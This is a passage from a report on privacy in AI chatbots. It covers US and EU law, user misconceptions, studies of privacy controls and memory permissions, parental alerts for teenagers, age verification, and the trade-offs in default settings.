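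HIPAA protects a blood test result held by a hospital, but usually not the copy a patient puts into a general-purpose chatbot, because the protection depends on who holds the information. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised this objection when OpenAI launched its health feature, according to Cloudwards' *ChatGPT Health’s Launches Amid Privacy, Security and Accuracy Concerns*.

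Companies can take on HIPAA duties by signing a "business associate agreement" with a healthcare provider. OpenAI offers such agreements for its clinical products but not for Health in ChatGPT. A patient may therefore have protection when using a chatbot supplied by their hospital but not when asking ChatGPT the same question at home.

Washington and Nevada regulate consumer health data outside hospitals, and OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some information in its health feature may fall under those laws. California counts information about health, sex life and sexual orientation as sensitive and lets residents limit its use, but King and colleagues point out that the law does not forbid companies from collecting it.

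### Children's privacy and companion chatbots

The federal children's privacy rule protects children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is that young. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent to share a child's information with third parties, unless the service cannot work without sharing it, and they may not keep the information indefinitely. The FTC specified that sharing children's data to train AI does not qualify for the exception.

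The rule does little to protect a ten-year-old who enters a false birth date on a service meant for older users, and it does not protect fifteen-year-olds at all. States have also begun to regulate chatbots for teenagers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, though most proposed bills never become law.

California enacted one such law in September 2026, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The alert could save a child's life, but it also sends parents new information about their child. If the child's distress is about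 being gay, a worried parent may ask what is wrong before the child is ready to tell them.

A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 bans 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must verify users' ages and then delete the age data. They must also offer a way to verify age without government ID, which matters to users who do not want an official document linked to their chats.

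These laws mainly govern how chatbots behave towards minors. Few of their reported provisions limit what a company may do with a conversation afterwards, although a Michigan bill that has passed one chamber would restrict training and data collection. Older adults who confide in the same companion chatbots do not get the protections reserved for minors.

### Europe's special categories of data

Article 9 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The protection depends on the type of information, so it applies whether a doctor or a chatbot company holds the data. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that it also covers information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, such as a partner's name. A man who mentions his husband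 while planning a holiday may therefore have given a chatbot specially protected data.

The article does not list gender identity. A transgender person's questions about hormones would probably count as health data, but it is less clear that a chosen name or pronoun would.

Training on chats unless users object is also hard to reconcile with Article 9, because failing to change a setting isn't explicit consent. Companies may argue that another exception applies. European regulators examining ChatGPT have rejected the idea of making users responsible for the personal data they type. OpenAI's European policy relies on consent for personalised advertising, but its American advertising test began with personalisation turned on.

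### Common beliefs and actual practice

| Belief | Actual practice |
|---|---|
| "Health-privacy law covers what I tell a chatbot." | In the United States, HIPAA usually does not. Some state laws may, and the GDPR protects health data in Europe. |
| "If I delete a chat, it's gone." | ChatGPT normally deletes it within 30 days. Google can keep a reviewed copy for three years, and a court can order a company to stop deleting. |
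| "A temporary chat leaves no trace." | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and a temporary chat can still draw on existing memories. |
| "Opting out keeps all my chats out of training." | It covers new chats, but at OpenAI and xAI a thumbs up or down can release a whole conversation. |
| "Only the AI sees what I type." | Staff or contractors can read some chats on all five services that Christakis studied. |
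| "Only the person I send a link to will see the chat." | Search engines have indexed shared chats from several companies. |
| "My parents can't learn anything unless they open my account." | A parent with a linked ChatGPT account can receive an alert about a serious safety concern. |
| "A chatbot is as confidential as a therapist or lawyer." | No special privilege covers AI conversations, and courts disagree about chats used to prepare a case. |
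| "Chatbot companies sell my conversations to advertisers." | All five services that Christakis studied promise not to sell users' data. OpenAI can still use past chats to choose ads. |

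## Design choices and the conflicts between them

A company could correct many of these beliefs by changing its product instead of asking people to reread the policy. It could warn people before they send something, let them see what the system remembers, or build the service so that staff cannot open chats. Researchers have tested several of these ideas on small groups of adults. Companies have launched others, mostly for teenagers, but have published little evidence of their effects.

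### A warning before the message leaves

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes ten computer science students who pasted birth dates and social security numbers into a copy of ChatGPT and became more careful after a notice pointed these details out. When a student pressed send, software searched the message for names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. If it found any, it held the message back and opened a panel beside the chat, where the student could replace a detail with a label, swap it for an invented one, make it vaguer (a year instead of a full birth date) or send the message unchanged.

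The panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. It probably doesn't explain much, because most of the students weren't careful in the first session, even though a questionnaire had asked them about protecting sensitive information at least a week earlier. At least a week after the second session, all ten students mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect themselves, up from three at the start.

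Students learned a technique from the panel but hardly any of the reasons for it. Only two opened its questions and answers about privacy, and only one read any of them. Two found the repeated interruptions tedious. Three thought at first that the panel had already removed the details it listed, a mistake that could lead someone to send those details unintentionally.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the software to find the kinds of detail they had planted in the tasks, and "I think I'm gay and my parents don't know" contains none of them. Masking would help an older man who pastes in a hospital letter, since the chatbot can explain his results without his address. It would do little for someone describing an eating disorder, because the sensitive part is what they need help with. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues mention another tool, Casper, that also warns about sensitive topics.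 A person in distress might see such a warning on almost every message and learn to ignore it or stop asking for help.

### Why people like the delete button

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, followed up their earlier interviews with a survey of 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. About 61% had received mental health care at some point. The researchers chose nine privacy and security controls after auditing 87 chatbot apps. Each participant read about four of them and imagined using a chatbot for anxiety, low mood or trouble in a relationship. They rated how each control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection and the help they expected, compared with not having it.

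The table compares each control with the option to delete a single conversation. An odds ratio of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use | Sense of protection | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07† | 1.11† | 0.74† |
| Anonymous chat, kept out of the history | 0.71† | 0.62 | 0.81† |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
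| Choose whether chats are private or public | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93† |
| Second login step, such as a texted code | 0.40 | 1.05† | 0.57 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Run the AI on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

† Not significantly different from deleting a conversation.

Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that low-ranked controls reduced willingness. But their estimates compare those controls with deletion, not with a chatbot that has no controls, so a low estimate may only mean that a control raised willingness less than deletion did.

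Many participants did not understand the technical options. One thought on-device processing meant picking up the conversation on another device, and another thought it was about speed. Seeing the training opt-out switch alerted many people to the possibility that their chats could be used for training, which they had not considered. A company that judged its design by how safe users felt would therefore have a reason to hide the switch.

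People's preferences are almost the reverse of how well each option would protect them from the company. On-device processing could keep a conversation off the company's servers altogether, while deletion can leave a copy there for weeks or longer. But deletion does remove the conversation from the person's own screen. Participants worried about a "snoopy spouse" and about relatives who knew their phone's password, and some didn't want to come across their own worst moments again. One cynic thought that deletion only protected "your AI girlfriend from your wife".

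About a third of participants said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would help them be more honest. A similar share doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people said both. These responses support offering deletion, but with caution. If someone says more because they expect to erase it, and a court order then requires the company to keep its copy, others could learn more about them than if deletion had never been offered.

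A second login step had the most mixed results. People felt it was as protective as deletion, but they were less willing to use a chatbot that had it. One participant said that logging in takes more energy when you're depressed, and another refused because the extra identification would legally tie them to the conversation. A product could require the extra step only for opening old conversations, so that people could start a new one immediately. This compromise is untested, and the ratings came from people imagining distress, who may choose differently when they are actually distressed.

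### Memory that asks first

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) distinguishes permission to keep a fact, permission to use it in a particular situation and permission to mention it openly. In one case from its interviews with AI companion users, a companion asked a user whether she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days earlier. A teenager might want a chatbot to remember their sexual orientation and use it in advice about coming out, but never mention it while a parent can see the screen.

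The Reconsider procedure has a model check whether a remembered fact is still true, whether the user would allow its use and whether it would improve the reply. The model then ignores the fact, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it or asks the user first. Using a fact without mentioning it can still reveal a secret. For example, advice about a dance that assumes a same-sex date would out a teenager even if it never mentioned orientation. Asking first can also reveal the secret unless the question leaves out the fact.

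In a test on 80 invented situations, two AI judges preferred replies written with Reconsider to replies without it, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. For two of the five models, from the GPT and Claude families, the advantage was too small to rule out chance. No companion users judged the replies. Reconsider is only an instruction, which a model may fail to follow, so a company that wanted to guarantee that a model never mentions a fact would have to keep that fact out of the model's input.

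Some users in both interview studies of memory wanted to inspect and edit what the system stored. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed also wanted to approve each memory when the system created it, limit its use and control what the system concluded about them. Control over these conclusions would help people whose passing symptom the system has recorded as a lasting trait. But a readable list of memories can also expose users, because a parent who would need hours to go through a year of chats could read a page with the line "is questioning their sexuality" in less than a minute. The list therefore needs stronger access controls than the chats do.

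### Separate permissions, and MESA-Bot

The ARC trial asked older adults separately about sharing with the AI, clinicians and care partners. A product could likewise ask for separate permission for each recipient and kind of information. A woman could let her doctor see her answers about sleep, let her son see only when she misses her medicines, and keep her conversations about loneliness to herself.

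MESA-Bot, a mental health chatbot for older adults, lets users withdraw consent, gives different roles different access, replaces users' identities with codes in its records, and keeps transcripts for only 48 hours by default. *Co-designing MESA-Bot* (Surani and Das, 2026) describes how the chatbot was designed with ten people aged 60 to 75 and reports interviews with 28 other older adults about the prototype. Of the 28, 23 were comfortable sharing at least some personal information. The other five mostly worried about who could access the information rather than about disclosing it.

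Participants also said that the privacy features, including an optional second login step, increased their trust. The same step put off Kwesi and colleagues' participants, perhaps because they were imagining using it while distressed instead of trying out a prototype for researchers. At emotionally difficult points, the older adults preferred ready-made buttons to free typing. Buttons may also protect privacy, since someone who presses "I feel low" doesn't reveal incidental details such as a daughter's name. The study tested only one prototype, so it can't show how much less people would have trusted a version without these features.

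Permissions fail if people share a login, as many older adults and caregivers do. A daughter who signs in as her mother can see whatever her mother can. Giving the daughter her own account would fix this only if she stopped using her mother's. Too many choices would also tire people, as the privacy cards did. A product would probably have to share almost nothing by default and ask about a recipient only when there was a reason to add one.

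### A sealed mode

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations on subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, would keep them only for a strictly limited time, and would let as few staff as possible read them. Anything the system learned for personalisation would stay inside the mode. Encryption and similar techniques would enforce much of this, so users would depend less on the company's promises. Meta's WhatsApp mode, which runs on hardware designed to block Meta's access, suggests that a large company can build at least part of such a system.

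Christakis acknowledges that the recommendations need testing. The survey of controls suggests one likely difficulty, since on-device processing, a similar protection, scored lowest on willingness. Kwesi and colleagues propose describing the result instead of the mechanism, with wording such as "Your conversations never leave your device", but they did not test whether this works better.

People also drift into sensitive subjects, as Vecchione and colleagues' participants did. By the time they noticed, they would have said a good deal outside the sealed mode, so they would need a way to move the conversation into it and erase the original. Using the mode could also be revealing. If only people with secrets use it, a husband who sees it on his wife's phone learns that she has a secret. The mode would hide people better if they also used it for routine matters such as tax returns.

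### What parents can see now

ChatGPT and Meta AI both let parents link to a teenager's account, but neither shows them the chats. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents may be notified if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if the company deactivates the account over conversations about violence. The notification briefly describes the concern. When OpenAI introduced these notifications, it described them as a response to possible self-harm, so the list of triggers appears to have grown.

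Linking also gives the parent control of some of the teenager's privacy settings, which the teenager then cannot change. One of these settings allows training on the teenager's chats and is on by default. A teenager who wanted to opt out would have to ask the parent or unlink the accounts. Either can unlink at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

Meta gives supervising parents alerts and a regular view of the topics their teenagers ask about. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents can see up to ten topics from the past seven days, and the teenager can see the same list. The topics are broad. "Relationships", for example, covers couples, families, friendships and "self-identity", and a question about a friend's siblings would also appear under it.

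In 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly activity report for parents that excluded chat logs and let teenagers decide whether to send it (THE Journal, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). The company later announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that parents can get reports on teenagers' activity.

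For children under 13, Google requires a parent to switch Gemini on, and emails the parent when the child first uses it. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that parents objected to emails telling children approaching 13 that they could soon remove parental supervision, and that Google then revised its policy. Anthropic did not accept minors when King and colleagues reviewed its policies in 2025. It would therefore treat a fifteen-year-old who lied about their age to get a Claude account as an adult, and would have no parent to alert.

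### One teenager under four alert settings

Suppose Sam, who is 15 and not out, asks a chatbot on Monday whether a crush on a same-sex friend means being gay. On Thursday night, Sam writes about not wanting to be alive. The table shows what happens to both messages under four arrangements. The last is based on *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here* (2026), an announcement by Bark, which sells monitoring software.

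| Setting | Who besides Sam may read the chats | What a parent learns from Monday's question | What a parent learns from Thursday's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline only, with no linked parent | Company staff, if software flags a chat | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alert after staff review, as on a linked ChatGPT account | Trained reviewers, if software flags a chat | Nothing | That reviewers have a serious concern about self-harm |
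| Alerts and weekly topics, as on Meta AI with supervision | Reviewers, if software flags a chat | That Sam asked about something under "Relationships" | That Sam may be at risk of suicide or self-harm |
| Outside monitoring, as with Bark on Gemini | Possibly Google's reviewers, and a parent if an alert quotes the chat, while Bark's software scans the text | Possibly that Sam's chat raised a concern about sexual content, and possibly Sam's own words | That software detected a concern about suicide or self-harm, and possibly Sam's own words |

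Neither ChatGPT's alerts nor Meta's list of topics includes Sam's words or directly tells a parent Sam's orientation. Monday's column matters most for the many teenagers who never write a message like Thursday's. Under the third setting, Sam might not get an answer, because Meta AI avoids romantic and sexual conversations with teenagers. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that parents see the topic even when the AI did not respond. Under the fourth, a parent could read Sam's question about a crush if the software classifies it as sexual and the alert quotes the text. Bark also sells to schools, so on a school laptop a teacher could be the first adult to know.

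On Thursday the parent learns that Sam is in danger but not why, and will naturally ask. A kind parent may save Sam's life and hear about the crush later, when Sam is ready. But if Sam's distress comes from a parent's remarks about gay people, the alert goes to the person Sam fears most and gives that parent a pressing reason to find out more. Turning the alerts off to protect LGBTQ+ young people from being outed would leave some of them without help, since many of those in The Trevor Project's study had considered suicide.

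OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alternative, so far for adults only. The user chooses one adult, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and the contact receives a short message without any of the chat. OpenAI's account of parental alerts mentions no such warning to the teenager, and the alerts go only to the linked parent or guardian.

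When linking accounts, a family could agree that alerts go to an aunt or a school counsellor as well as or instead of a parent, though some parents would refuse. The teenager could also be warned before an alert is sent, but may then stop writing or move to another app. No published trial seems to have compared these arrangements.

### Who reads the chats to find a crisis

A chatbot can offer a helpline number without anyone else reading the conversation, because the model already processes the message to reply. Google's update to Gemini does something like this, directing people to a hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Alerts to other people usually involve staff, because mistaken alerts do harm.

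Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical 100,000 teenagers are in danger, and that the software detects 90 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 999 teenagers who were not in danger, more than 90% of everyone flagged. Reviewers can stop most of those false alerts, but only by reading the private conversations of all 999 teenagers.

The reviewers' instructions matter too. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says that staff check every flagged chat for now and that the company will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. That is reasonable if an unnecessary alert leads only to an awkward conversation, but such an alert does more harm in a home where the parent reacts with anger or starts searching the teenager's phone.

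Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year over posts on Facebook and Instagram. A visit from emergency services could save someone's life, but it is also what some people with mental health conditions fear most. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' survey thought that being too honest could lead to a police visit. If people say less for that reason, the system will miss some of those it was built to find. Nobody appears to have measured how many people hold back.

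A sealed mode would make this conflict worse. The model could still suggest a helpline, and software inside the sealed system could in principle alert a contact the user had chosen. But staff could not check the alert without opening the seal, so the company would have to accept more false alarms or send alerts only in the clearest cases. Users could at least know beforehand which rule applied. For ordinary chats, Christakis recommends telling users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to human review, or giving them a log of the kinds of access to their chats.

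### Age checks

To protect minors, a service has to find out which of its users are minors. OpenAI uses software to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and adults wrongly classed as minors can verify their age to remove the teenage restrictions. According to Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, adults who want open-ended chats on Character.AI must take a selfie, and may have to show identification if the selfie doesn't settle their age. It also says that someone can still open an account without a check by entering an age between 13 and 17.

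These checks collect a face image or a document from adults to restrict children. For most adults that is a nuisance, but a transgender woman may have an identity card with a name and photograph she no longer uses, and the check would disclose that history to a company before she types anything. The man who avoided leaving a record of his gender identity would probably leave the site. Hobbs and colleagues warn that age-verification laws and social media restrictions are making it harder to participate anonymously in online communities. Before chatbots, people often asked about sensitive subjects on Reddit from throwaway accounts, and they now take some of those questions to chatbots.

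Estimating age from behaviour avoids asking for an identity document but relies on inference, and the model that Zaman and Garimella tested did badly with older users. A system that made similar mistakes could put a retired woman in the teenage version, and she would have to prove her age to leave it. Companies' own estimators may well be more accurate, since they can use more than text.

To limit what an age check collects, a chatbot company could have an outside service examine the user's identity document, report only that the user is over 18, and delete the rest, as New York's new law will require for age data. The company would never hold the document, but both it and the user would have to trust the service.

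### Summaries for care partners

An assistant that notices an older man preparing to send his savings to a stranger could warn his daughter in time to stop him. The same assistant could tell her every week that he hasn't left the house, which is the kind of reporting that residents complained of as "tattling". Both functions report his behaviour to a relative, and a company could easily sell them as one feature.

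A fraud alert and a weekly summary need different designs. The alert can cover one unusual payment and go first to the man, then to a contact if he doesn't respond. It can leave out what he told the assistant about the woman he met online, which may be the most humiliating part. A weekly summary is much harder to limit because it is meant to give a general impression of how he is doing. It would probably be more acceptable if he could see it before it went out, as teenagers on Meta AI can see the topic list their parents get.

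Relatives also defraud older people, though nobody in Zou and colleagues' interviews named them as a threat. A fraud alert that goes automatically to whoever set up the older person's tablet might reach the relative taking the money. Letting the older person choose a contact who has no access to their accounts would reduce that risk, though an older person under a relative's control may not be free to choose.

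Dementia complicates these design choices. Older adults who want to share more only if their health declines, as those in Chang and colleagues' research did, could specify in advance who would decide when their health had declined enough and what that person could then see.

### One strong default or settings for each group

Few people change their settings. Hardly any of the British users, for example, had opted out of training. A company's default settings will therefore apply to most members of every group. Strong privacy defaults might turn training off, keep chats for a short time and leave sensitive subjects out of memory unless the user approved them.

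A default for everyone also means that people don't have to identify themselves. To offer a special mode for LGBTQ+ users, a company would have to ask who they are or infer it, and a leak of that label could out a closeted user. In Europe, the label would also count as specially protected data in most cases. Inference would give some straight users a setting that puzzled them and leave some gay users without protection. A setting for "people with depression" would have the same problems, and the German survey suggests it would miss many people who confide in chatbots without a diagnosis.

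The main argument against a single default is that people need different things. Many of Kwesi and colleagues' participants valued memory because they didn't have to start again each time, as they would with a new therapist. Turning memory off for everyone would hurt a person with a long illness more than someone who asks for recipes. The participants also disagreed about accounts: 121 felt safer with a login because it kept others out, while 110 felt safer when nothing linked them to the conversation.

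That disagreement seems to depend on whom people fear. Ratings did not differ significantly between the anxiety, low mood and relationship versions of the survey, but all three concerned emotional support, so the result is only weak evidence about identity or age. A product could ask people whom they want to keep a conversation from, and offer "others who use this device" and "the company" as answers. Choosing the first would add a lock and hide notifications, and choosing the second would open something like a sealed mode. A gay teenager, a woman with a controlling husband and a man planning a surprise party could all give the same answer, so the company would not learn a person's situation from it.

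The default would still matter, because someone in distress may skip the question. Earlier research cited by Kwesi and colleagues found that more control can also lead people to disclose more, so each option has to provide the protection it promises. Companies would lose some of the chats they use to train and improve their models. A few of the people in Kwesi and colleagues' earlier interviews were glad to contribute their chats, and they could still opt in.

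Minors are the hardest group to cover with a universal default because alerts, parental links and limits on romantic role-play all require a company to know that a user is a child. A company can limit training on conversations and how long it stores them without knowing a user's age. Those limits would also protect a nine-year-old who gave a false birth date and an 85-year-old who confides in the same companion app.
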